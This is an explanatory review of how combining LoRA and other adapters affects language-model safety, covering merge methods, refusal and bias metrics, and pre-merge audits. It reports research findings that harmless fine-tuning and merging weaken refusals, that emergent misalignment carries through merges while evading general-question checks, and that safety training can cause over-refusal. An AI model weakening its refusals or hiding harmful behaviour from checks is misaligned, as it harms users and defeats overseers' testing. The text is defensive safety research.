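# Preserving Safety Behaviour When Fine-Tuned Adapters Are Combined in Language Models

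## Adapters, ways of combining them, and what counts as safety behaviour

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers train it on a large amount of text and then usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who wants the model to do something more, such as write database queries, can fine-tune it by continuing its training on examples of that task. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces another complete copy of the model. A cheaper alternative is an adapter, a small set of added weights that a developer trains for one purpose while the original model, called the base model, stays frozen.

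Because adapters are small and separate, people share them and try to use several at once. A company might want to combine an adapter for legal drafting with another that strengthens refusals. Each may work well alone but damage the other when both are active, which researchers call interference. How much of a safeguard survives depends partly on how the developer combines the adapters and partly on which safeguard one measures.

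### What an adapter changes

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) proposed the bottleneck adapter in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer a vector of d numbers represents each token (a word or part of one). The bottleneck adapter is a small network inside the layer that reduces the d numbers to a much smaller m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the adapter's input. Each module has 2md + d + m weights, and Houlsby and colleagues put two in every layer. The weights start near zero, so at first the module passes its input through almost unchanged. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, adapters averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained weights per task. Removing the modules restores the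 base model, provided that the layer-normalisation weights trained alongside them are also reset to their original values.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no new layers. In the design by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a weight matrix W₀ stays frozen and training produces an update to add to it:

ΔW = sBA

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is small. For a matrix with 4096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, sizes that appear in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 weights, which is 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, would need about 354 gigabytes with LoRA and 35 terabytes as full copies.

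The scaling number s is easy to overlook. Hu and colleagues set it to α/r, where α is a constant that the developer picks. The guide *LoRA*, for Hugging Face's adapter library, also describes a variant with α/√r. For α = 32 and r = 8, the first formula gives 4 and the second about 11.3, so anyone who merges an adapter by hand with the wrong formula adds an update almost three times too strong or too weak.

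*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "task vector", written τ, for the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning. Adding a multiple of τ to the base weights gives a new model, θ_new = θ_base + λτ, where λ is the merge coefficient. Setting λ = 1 restores the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0 leaves the base model. With LoRA, no subtraction is needed because the task vector is sBA in every adapted matrix and zero everywhere else.

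### Four ways of using adapters together

**Adding weights.** Merging adds several scaled updates to the base model's weights before the model is used, giving W₀ + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that the merged model needs no more compute to run than any one of the models combined in it. They also explain why those models should share a starting checkpoint. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the extra loss from averaging two trained models is at most proportional to the squared distance between their weights, and models with a common origin tend to lie close together. However, this bound applies to average loss on a task and does not limit how much refusal behaviour can change.

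Software does not always perform the sum above. According to AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, a page of documentation for the open-source Adapters library, the default for LoRA is to average the A matrices and the B matrices separately. With two adapters at one half each, and leaving s aside, the product is then

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each adapter's own update is applied at a quarter of its strength, where the developer may have expected half, and the result includes two cross terms that nobody trained. The library can also add the full products and compress their sum back to a chosen rank. By default it normalises the coefficients, so 1 and 1 become 0.5 and 0.5. These settings could greatly weaken a safety adapter even if it doesn't conflict with the other adapter.

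Adding adapter updates together often gives poor results, even when the sum is computed correctly. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, judge basic merging unsatisfactory in most cases, especially where tasks interfere. Researchers have devised merge rules, such as TIES and DARE, that set some of the values in each update to zero before combining them.

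Merging can be reversed only by someone who still has the adapter, so a person who downloads only the merged model cannot separate the two. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from the merged weights recovers the original weights, W₀. Hugging Face's library has one command that merges an adapter but keeps its weights, which lets another command undo the merge. A third command merges the adapter and drops its weights from memory.

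**Stacking** keeps the adapters separate and runs them one after another within each layer, so the output of the first becomes the input of the next. *MAD-X* (2020), a framework for transferring a skill from one language to another, trains a task adapter on top of a fixed English adapter, then replaces the English adapter with one for another language, such as Quechua. The task adapter is therefore trained with another adapter beneath it. Two adapters trained separately lack this preparation, and swapping their order can change the result.

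Stacking leaves every weight unchanged, and deactivating an adapter removes its effect. But bottleneck adapters slow the model down, because they add computation that must finish before the next step can start. Hu and colleagues measured 19.8 milliseconds for one short input on GPT-2 medium, a small older model, without bottleneck adapters, and 23.9 or 25.8 milliseconds with them, depending on the design. With 32 inputs at once, the slowdown shrank to 2 or 3%.

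**A learned fusion layer.** *AdapterFusion* (Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) runs all the adapters side by side and adds an attention layer that sets how much weight each adapter's output gets, for each token and at each layer of the model. The base model and adapters stay frozen, and only the fusion layer is trained, on examples of the target task. Across 16 language-understanding datasets, the mean accuracy was 77.33%, compared with 76.05% for single adapters. Removing the fusion layer undoes the combination. *I2I* (2023) reports that the fusion layer for one task has between 20 and 40% as many weights as the pretrained model. AdapterHub lists the fusion layer as available for bottleneck adapters and one related type, but not for LoRA.

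A related method takes less compute by replacing the learned weighting with fixed numbers. Poth, Sterz and colleagues (2023), in *Adapters*, call this output averaging and contrast it with averaging the adapters' parameters, which takes no longer to run than a single adapter.

**Switching at run time.** The last option is to keep several adapters in memory and activate one per request. This leaves the weights unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes commands that activate one of the loaded adapters, or disable all of them and return to the base model. The serving program vLLM lets each request name its adapter. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes the overhead as "minimal", although Hugging Face warns of a slowdown in its own library when one batch mixes many adapters.

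Switching avoids interference in the weights by never having two adapters active at once, but this means the safety adapter contributes nothing when the coding adapter answers a request. A selection rule can also fail silently. For example, vLLM lets developers register default adapters for audio or images, but it applies none of them when a prompt contains several kinds of input, each with its own registered adapter. vLLM's documentation also advises against loading new adapters into a running production server outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

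*Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on ordinary tasks. It combined ten LoRA adapters on Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and measured the average loss over 256 tasks. Averaging the outputs of all ten adapters beat merging but required ten runs of the model per prediction. Routing, which chooses the mixture of adapters afresh for each input, did best among the methods that do not know the task in advance. However, the merging method averaged the A and B matrices separately, so with ten equal shares each adapter's own update entered at a hundredth of its strength. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that kind of merging than against adding the full updates. The measured loss also gives little indication of whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

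### Which behaviours count, and how to score them

A combination can leave one safeguard standing and ruin another, so each needs its own score.

For harmful requests, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of those requests to which the model gives a harmful, compliant answer. If 30 of 200 such requests succeed, the rate is 15%. The attack success rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor useful to an attacker. A badly merged model may produce gibberish, for example, and so have a very low attack success rate for a reason unrelated to safety.

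The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a server. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Bias is harder to measure. A model that ranks job applications should not let a protected attribute, such as gender or age, affect the ranking. One test is to train a small classifier to predict the writer's gender from the vectors the model computes for a set of texts, then measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen. Lower accuracy means that less of the attribute remains in a form this classifier can use. The accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because if 70% of the writers are men, a classifier that always answers "man" is right 70% of the time without using the vectors.

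Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) stress that information inside a model may not show up in its answers, and they built *BBQ* to test the answers themselves. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of social bias and two combinations of them. In one example, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The ambiguous version stops there, and the right answer is some wording of "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the boy finds the class too easy and the girl is scared of failing, so the text gives the answer. Each version also comes with the reverse question, who is good at maths, to avoid mistaking a general habit of answering "the girl" for a stereotype. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) defines the biased answers as "the girl" when the question is who is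 bad at maths and "the boy" when it is who is good.

The BBQ bias score for disambiguated questions is

s_dis = 2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions the same expression gets a further factor, the error rate:

s_amb = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Positive scores mean a lean towards stereotypes and negative scores a lean against them, as in *PakBBQ* (2025), a version of the test for Pakistan. Some papers, including *MASCRDM* (2026), multiply the score by 100, so *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) gives the range as −100 to +100, with values near zero indicating little bias. *PakBBQ* gives the second formula as (1 − accuracy) × s_dis, which a reader could take to mean the ratio from the disambiguated questions. Counting the biased answers among the ambiguous questions is the more sensible reading. Anyone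 who publishes a score should state which they used, because the difference can make comparisons misleading.

The ambiguous score can also improve while the model gets worse. Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions, saying "unknown" to 800 and giving the stereotyped answer to 150 of the other 200. Its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.10. After a merge, it says "unknown" to only 400 and gives the stereotyped answer to 330 of the other 600. Its score falls to 0.6 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.06, even though it gives more than twice as many stereotyped answers. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions does show the damage, dropping from 80% to 40%.

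### Retention

These scores describe one model at a time. To judge a combination, one needs to know how much of an adapter's benefit came through it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, define retention as

retention = (score after merging − base score) ÷ (adapter-alone score − base score)

Suppose a base model refuses 60% of harmful requests, and a safety adapter raises that to 95%. Merging the safety adapter with a coding adapter lowers the rate to 74%. Retention is (74 − 60) ÷ (95 − 60) = 0.40, so the merged model has lost three fifths of the safety adapter's improvement. A retention of 0 means that the merged model refuses as often as the base model, and a negative value means that it refuses less often.

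Many results in the merging literature use a measure that makes merging look better. Ilharco and colleagues report that adding pairs of task vectors for image classification kept 98.9% of accuracy on average, and that the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. They divide the merged model's accuracy by the specialised model's, without subtracting the base model's. By that measure, the invented safety merge would score 74 ÷ 95, or 78%, which makes the loss look modest.

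Retention is noisy when an adapter's own gain is small. If the adapter adds only two points, a one-point difference, which could easily be chance, changes retention by a half. The plain formula still works for the attack success rate, where lower is better, because the minus signs cancel. Tang and colleagues' full version replaces any denominator below a tiny positive number with that number, so the attack success rate must first be converted to a score where higher is better, such as 100% minus the rate. Retention can also differ between the adapters being combined. The coding adapter in the example might keep nearly all of its gain. Tang and colleagues therefore report the lowest retention in a set as well as the average, because a high mathematics score does not make up for lost refusals.

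Often the merge contains no safety adapter, and the refusals come from the base model. Retention is then undefined because its denominator is zero. The remaining option is to compare the attack success and over-refusal rates of the base and combined models on the same requests.

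## How combining adapters weakens safety

When a merged model refuses fewer harmful requests than its base model, either an adapter's training or the merging itself may have weakened refusal. Changing the merge rule can help if merging caused the loss but does little if the adapter's training did.

### Losses that come before the merge

Training on harmless data alone can weaken refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on general instruction datasets such as Alpaca, which pairs ordinary requests with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of responses with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller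 batches generally weakened safety further. Their proposed explanations were catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier behaviour when a model learns something new, and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless.

Those models are now old, and the main experiments on Llama changed every weight, but the problem also affects adapters on newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on medical questions, general instructions or school mathematics weakens refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B.

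Later work also found that the damage varies widely. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found only modest safety losses from training on ordinary harmless data. The losses grew when the examples taught a model to answer harmless requests it would previously have refused, because the model could then start answering harmful ones too. An adapter meant to reduce over-refusal is therefore especially suspect. Among medical models, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The effect also depends on the base model, so a good result on one model doesn't show that the same training data is safe for another.

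Training on arithmetic can weaken refusals partly because refusal often depends on the first few words of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced a version of the model without safety training to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The two models differed mostly in the probabilities of the opening tokens. Fine-tuning the safe model on 100 harmful examples also changed these probabilities the most, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. They argue that the same weakness probably explains much of the safety loss from harmless data, although this experiment used harmful data.

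Safety training can be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method with one that introduces the training examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. A base model trained this way might stay safer after a merge, but the experiment did not involve merging.

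*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further explanations from other researchers. Refusal may depend on a small fraction of the weights, or the model may revert towards what it learned in its original training, which used far more data than the safety training. Similarity between the new data and the safety data also seems to matter. Several of these explanations could apply to the same adapter.

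When refusal is shallow, testing adapters one at a time can miss a safety failure that appears only after they are merged. Suppose the base model starts its response to a harmful request with a refusal with probability 0.90, and a coding adapter and a legal adapter each lower this to 0.70. If the software always picks the likelier opening, the model still refuses with either adapter alone, so both pass the test. But each adapter has cut the odds of refusal from 9 to 1 down to 7 to 3, a factor of almost four. If the two effects multiply, the probability that the merged model starts with a refusal falls to 0.38, so it complies. Comparing the probabilities of the opening tokens, as well as the final answers, would reveal the problem before the merge.

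The basic diagnosis compares the base model, the base model with each adapter alone, and the combination. If the base model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the base model with the coding adapter refuses 75%, and the merged model refuses 74%, the coding adapter probably accounts for most of the loss. The comparison also requires adapters that work as intended. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that one defective adapter in a four-adapter merge roughly doubled the apparent loss in mathematics performance, from 10.5 to 21.7 percentage points.

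### What addition does to the updates

Tang and colleagues list several ways that adding updates can go wrong. Their retention figures come from a simulator and pilot runs, so the list works better as a set of things to check than as a ranking of causes.

The simplest way combining adapters can weaken safety is cancellation. Suppose a safety adapter changes two weights by (2, 1), in some small unit, and a task adapter changes the same weights by (−2, 1). The sum is (0, 2), so the safety adapter's change to the first weight is lost. If the task adapter's change is also (2, 1), the sum is (4, 2), which is in the intended direction but twice as large. With two safety adapters, this doubling could make the model refuse too much. Setting both merge coefficients to one half fixes the doubling by restoring (2, 1), but the cancelled case becomes (0, 1), and the change to the first weight is still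 missing.

Cosine similarity distinguishes the two cases. It is the sum of the products of the two updates' corresponding weights, divided by the product of the updates' lengths. It is −0.6 for the cancelling pair and 1 for the doubling pair. A value near 0 means the updates are roughly orthogonal (at right angles), which people often take as a sign that a merge is safe.

A cosine similarity near zero doesn't reliably show that two adapters won't interfere. The updates (3, 1) and (1, −3) have a cosine of exactly 0, but they push the second weight in opposite directions, which is called a sign conflict, and their sum is (4, −2). Across billions of weights, agreements and conflicts can balance out to a cosine near zero while many individual weights end up far from the values one of the adapters depends on. Tang and colleagues suggest weighting the comparison by Fisher information, an estimate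 of how sharply the model's predictions respond to a change in each weight, because a small conflict in a sensitive weight can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

Two LoRA adapters can also interfere by responding to the same inputs. In the update BA, the matrix A selects features of the input vector, and B determines what the adapter adds to the output in response. Suppose a safety adapter and a task adapter have rank-1 updates b₁aᵀ and b₂aᵀ. Because they share the vector a, both are active on exactly the same inputs. If b₁ and b₂ are orthogonal, the cosine between the updates is zero, because it is proportional to b₁ · b₂. Comparing the full updates would therefore show no overlap, even though the task adapter changes the output whenever the safety adapter is active. Comparing the two A matrices separately from the two B matrices would reveal the shared inputs.

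Even that comparison can miss interference that passes from layer to layer. Suppose the safety adapter changes only an early layer, by Δ₁, and the task adapter changes only a later one, by Δ₂. They have no weights in common. Ignoring the nonlinear steps in between, the merged model turns an input x into

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Δ₁x + Δ₂W₁x + Δ₂Δ₁x

The last term appears only when both adapters are present, and neither developer trained or tested it. A real model has many more such terms because it has dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them. Detecting them requires running the model on one adapter's inputs and measuring how far the other adapter shifts the model's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a similar case, in which merging brought back reasoning text that should have stayed hidden.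 It traces the problem to conflicts between activations, mainly in the final layers.

In one large test, simple measurements of an adapter's weights barely predicted what survived merging. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA adapters on Llama-3.2-3B, each to correct the model's wrong answer to a single factual question, and merged them with randomly chosen others. The length of an adapter's update had a correlation of only 0.10 with how often the correction survived, and its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its main direction, had a correlation of 0.09. Corrections survived more often when the base model had come close to choosing the right answer before training, and this was a better predictor than either measurement.

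Rahamim and colleagues found a similar pattern for 81 adapters trained on whole tasks, but this evidence is weaker because they did not subtract the base model's accuracy from their scores. If the finding about single facts carries over to refusals, a safety adapter that strengthens an existing tendency to refuse should survive being combined better than one that teaches refusal from scratch. This prediction needs testing before anyone relies on it, because refusing a request may not work like recalling a fact.

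### What a merge passes on

Even without interference, a merge that works as intended can transfer unwanted behaviour. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merge methods pass on misalignment along with expertise, so one poorly aligned model can compromise a merge with well-aligned ones. Their remedy is to treat safety as another skill that the merge should preserve. They generate synthetic examples for safety and for each area of expertise, and feed both to merge methods that use data to decide how to combine the models. The remedy cannot be applied to a plain sum with fixed coefficients, because that method does not use examples.

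Safety can also decline when one of the merged models lacks it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes averaging instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own unaligned checkpoint. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the unaligned checkpoint's share rose, then levelled off near that checkpoint's own score. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the unaligned checkpoint. This is plausible and fits these results, but it is not guaranteed, because a model's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights.

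Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied traits that nobody trained for. They used adapters with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad advice had also made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For both Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice. They used a language model to identify which of the coherent answers were misaligned, and its labels matched one human annotator's on 90% of a sample of 62 answers.

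When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial adapters, the merged models kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment expected from a weighted average of the two parents, across the mixtures they tried. When the partner was a harmless adapter instead, the misalignment fell to about 1% at an equal mix.

The broad misalignment also faded faster than the narrow behaviour. With the medical adapter at 60% and a harmless one at 40%, the Qwen model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice. Broad misalignment was significantly more fragile in 22 of 28 comparisons, which covered four adapters at seven mixing levels, and the narrow behaviour was never significantly more fragile. In most of these experiments, Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless adapter's update to match the length of the first adapter's. Without scaling, a mathematics adapter gave the same pattern, but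 a strongly aligned retrieval adapter removed both kinds of misalignment when it made up only 10% of the mixture.

Because harmful answers fade faster on general questions than on the adapter's training subject, a safety check can miss them. Someone who merges a suspicious adapter with harmless ones and then asks only general questions may find nothing wrong, even though the model still gives dangerous medical advice. The test has to include the subject the adapter was trained on.

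A further experiment may partly explain why the traits fade at different rates. Zhou and Rodolà deleted parts of an adapter's update without merging it with anything. On Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of the medical adapter's changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. When they deleted entries at random, the narrow behaviour always survived better than the broad one. This suggests that the update stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly, so that behaviour can survive more deletions.

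Merging also failed to create an ability that neither adapter had. Zhou and Rodolà worked with adapters that answer questions about another model's activations. An adapter trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word hidden by the other model 23.7% of the time, while merges of two adapters trained on those tasks separately did so 12.6% of the time at best. Merging may fail in the same way for some safety behaviour. For example, recognising a malicious request in a specialised programming language takes knowledge of both the language and the danger, and merging a coding adapter with a refusal adapter may not combine the two.

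### When refusal does the damage

Safety training can also weaken a capability when models are merged. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a model with one billion weights. The first learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, using about 9,000 examples. The second learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, using about 262,000 examples. Both were full fine-tunes rather than adapters, but merging adds their task vectors in the same way.

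Choudhary and colleagues merged the two models at equal weight with four methods. Linear averaging and SLERP gave nearly identical results here, although SLERP follows an arc between the models. TIES drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, and DARE-TIES deletes changes at random before applying TIES. The table gives the results in percent, with over-refusal calculated from the share of harmless prompts each model answered.

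| Model | Harm grading accuracy | Jailbreaks refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| Harm grader alone | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Refusal model alone | 0.8 | 88.0 | 26.2 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 19.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 19.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 25.7 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 27.1 |

By the retention formula, the linear merge kept 88% of the refusal model's gain over the base model but only 16% of the grader's gain. A developer who tested only for jailbreaks would consider the merge a success because those tests would miss the loss in grading ability.

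It is less clear that the merged models had lost the ability to recognise harm. Random guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so scores below 1% suggest that a model was hardly giving grades at all. A model that refuses a prompt gets no credit for grading it, even if it detected the harm. By contrast, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning of models that take spoken input suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact inside the model. In both cases, a model's response may not show whether it detected harm. The grader's 0.8% in the refusal column needs similar care, because replying to a jailbreak with a harm grade is not complying with it.

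Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the refusal update. The two task vectors were almost orthogonal (cosine 0.011), but the refusal update was four to five times as long as the grading update in every layer. Where the two updates had opposite signs, the refusal sign prevailed 73.5% of the time. To test the explanation, they retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced the number of large changes. Grading accuracy still stayed at 10.5% or lower under linear averaging, SLERP and TIES. Under DARE-TIES it rose to 20.0%, but the refusal rate for jailbreaks fell to 29.2%, about the base model's level.

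Size matters for at least some merge methods, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller training set also produced a weaker refusal model, so the two effects are hard to separate. Dilution is another possible explanation, since an equal merge halves the grading update whatever it is merged with. A good control is to apply the grading update alone at half strength. If grading accuracy still falls to 10%, the refusal update is not the cause. The weak correlations in Rahamim and colleagues' work don't contradict the size explanation, because they concern the length of one adapter's update, not the imbalance between two.

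### One safety adapter among several task adapters

If a developer averages one safety adapter with four task adapters, the safety update is applied at a fifth of its strength. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, a behaviour that only one adapter carried had mostly disappeared by the time that adapter's share fell to a half. Refusal might be more robust than bad medical advice, especially if the base model already refuses, but it would have to be much more robust to survive at a fifth.

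Adding the updates at full strength avoids the dilution, but the task updates combined can still be much larger than the safety update. If the four task updates are orthogonal and each is as long as the safety update, their sum is twice as long as the safety update, because the squares of the lengths add up. If they all point the same way, their sum is four times as long. A safety adapter trained on far more data than the others could have the opposite effect, as in Choudhary and colleagues' merges, and leave a model that refuses well but has lost its other skills.

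A more troubling possibility is that several task adapters trained on harmless data have each weakened refusal a little, and in a similar way. If so, averaging would preserve that shared weakness, much as it preserved the misalignment that the medical and financial adapters had in common, while the effect of the one adapter that strengthens refusal would fade. None of these experiments tested exactly this combination, but the possibility is a good reason to measure how each task adapter affects refusal before relying on a single safety adapter to make up for all of them.

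## Checking each adapter before combining it

Some checks on an adapter take seconds because they only involve reading its files. Scoring its refusals takes longer because the model has to answer hundreds of requests. It makes sense to check the files first and run the slower tests only on adapters that pass.

### Checks on the files

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Lenny Aharon, Neta Glazer and Lior Aharon set out to merge four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the four they first picked were defective.

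The first check is whether the adapter was trained on the exact version of the base model in use. An adapter's update is meant for one particular set of weights, but successive versions of a model often have the same architecture, so an adapter for one loads onto another without an error. The hub page for one of the defective adapters listed it for Llama 3.1, while its configuration file named Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base. Comparing the name in the configuration file with that of the model in use was enough to catch the mismatch. This check is reliable only if the configuration file is correct, and it can raise false alarms when the same weights are available under two names.

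Running the model briefly is a poor substitute for this check. Aharon and colleagues ran ten short prompts with and without each adapter and compared the most likely next token. The wrong-base adapter left that token unchanged for 80% of the prompts, compared with 60 to 80% for the four adapters they accepted, so its result did not stand out.

The second check is the size of the update, which they calculate as

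N = √( Σ ‖sBA‖² )

The sum runs over all the adapted matrices, and ‖sBA‖ is the Frobenius norm of sBA, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. N is therefore the length of the whole task vector. Multiplying s, B and A before taking the norm matters because doubling B and halving A changes their separate norms but not the product or the model.

Aharon and colleagues rejected any adapter with N below 1.0. The second defective adapter, supposedly for coding, had a norm of 0.02 and left the model's behaviour almost unchanged. The accepted adapters had norms of 16.62 (mathematics), 1.73 (coding), 1.55 (medicine) and 1.07 (general language). They report that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same decisions, but any threshold above 1.07 would reject the general-language adapter. The threshold of 1.0 may not suit other models, because N tends to be smaller when an adapter changes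 fewer or smaller matrices.

A size check catches adapters that do nothing but misses harmful ones, such as the wrong-base adapter, which passed easily with a norm of about 46. The norms are still worth recording, because the accepted mathematics update had more than 15 times the norm of the general-language one and could dominate a merge.

The third check is a file fingerprint, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. The owner of a public adapter can replace the file without changing its name, so comparing fingerprints shows whether the adapter being merged is the one that was tested. The comparison does not measure the adapter's quality. Aharon and colleagues published part of a standard fingerprint, SHA-256, for each of their six candidate adapters.

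Other file checks can miss both defects. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 public adapters for the same Llama model. They required a licence and a standard file format, and removed adapters that had mismatched matrix shapes or whose weights were invalid or abnormally large. An adapter made for Llama 3 can still pass these filters because its matrices have the same shapes, and a near-empty one can pass because its weights are valid.

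### What the defective adapters did to a merge

Aharon and colleagues measured the damage by adding adapters together at full strength and testing the resulting models on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the change from the base model in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Adapters merged | GSM8K | Change | HumanEval | Change |
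|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.7 | – | 62.8 | – |
| Four accepted adapters | 61.5 | −9.2 | 47.6 | −15.2 |
| Accepted four + near-empty adapter | 61.2 | −9.6 | 47.6 | −15.2 |
| Accepted four + wrong-base adapter | 38.1 | −32.7 | 40.9 | −21.9 |
| Accepted four + both defective adapters | 36.7 | −34.0 | 42.7 | −20.1 |
| Original four, including both defective adapters | 49.1 | −21.7 | 40.2 | −22.6 |

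The original set lost 21.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 9.2 for the accepted set. The original set contained both defective adapters in place of the accepted coding and medical ones. Since the near-empty adapter had almost no effect, the wrong-base adapter probably accounts for nearly all the difference. Adding only the wrong-base adapter to the four accepted adapters raised the loss to 32.7 points.

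The paper's main results table gives a loss of 10.5 points for the accepted four, while the later ablation gives 9.2 for the same adapters and merge. Aharon and colleagues attribute the difference to updates in the testing software. The difference is also about the size of the standard error, 1.3 points. It is fairer to compare 21.7 with 9.2 than with 10.5, because 21.7 and 9.2 both come from the later runs.

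It is less certain that the wrong base caused the damage. The rejected update was nearly three times as long as the longest accepted one, so it might have done similar harm to the model it was made for. Merging it into Llama 3 would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also measured mathematics and programming rather than refusals, so it doesn't show how much a wrong-base adapter weakens safety.

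To estimate how common these defects are, Aharon and colleagues searched the Hugging Face Hub for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and audited 40 randomly chosen results for each model. Six of the 80 passed (7.5%), all of them for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 listed a different base model and 11 had a norm near zero.

The pass rate is low partly because the search returned adapters made for other base models. An adapter for Mistral v0.2, for example, fails this audit but may work well on v0.2. However, only 6 of the 20 Llama adapters that loaded and named the right base also passed the size check.

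The Mistral replication used four other adapters, chosen by hand. Two were for the wrong model version: the coding adapter was for v0.1 and the creative-writing adapter for v0.2. Their norms of 3.6 and 7.2 would have passed a size check, so only the version check caught them. Merging the other two at full strength lowered GSM8K accuracy from 49.8% to 44.7%. On both models, halving the merge coefficients avoided nearly all of the GSM8K loss.

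### The adapter's own task score

An adapter that passes the file checks may still perform poorly. Testing the skill it is supposed to add, with only that adapter attached to the base model, shows how well it works.

The four accepted Llama adapters did poorly on this. The mathematics adapter raised the score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, from 15.4% to 16.4%. Aharon and colleagues call this a clear gain, but it is smaller than the standard error of 1.6 points. The coding adapter lowered HumanEval from 62.8% to 59.8%, which is also within the error. The general-language adapter gained 2.6 points on a test of truthfulness, a borderline result, and the medical adapter had no medical test. Because the gains are so small, any measurement of retention would mostly reflect noise.

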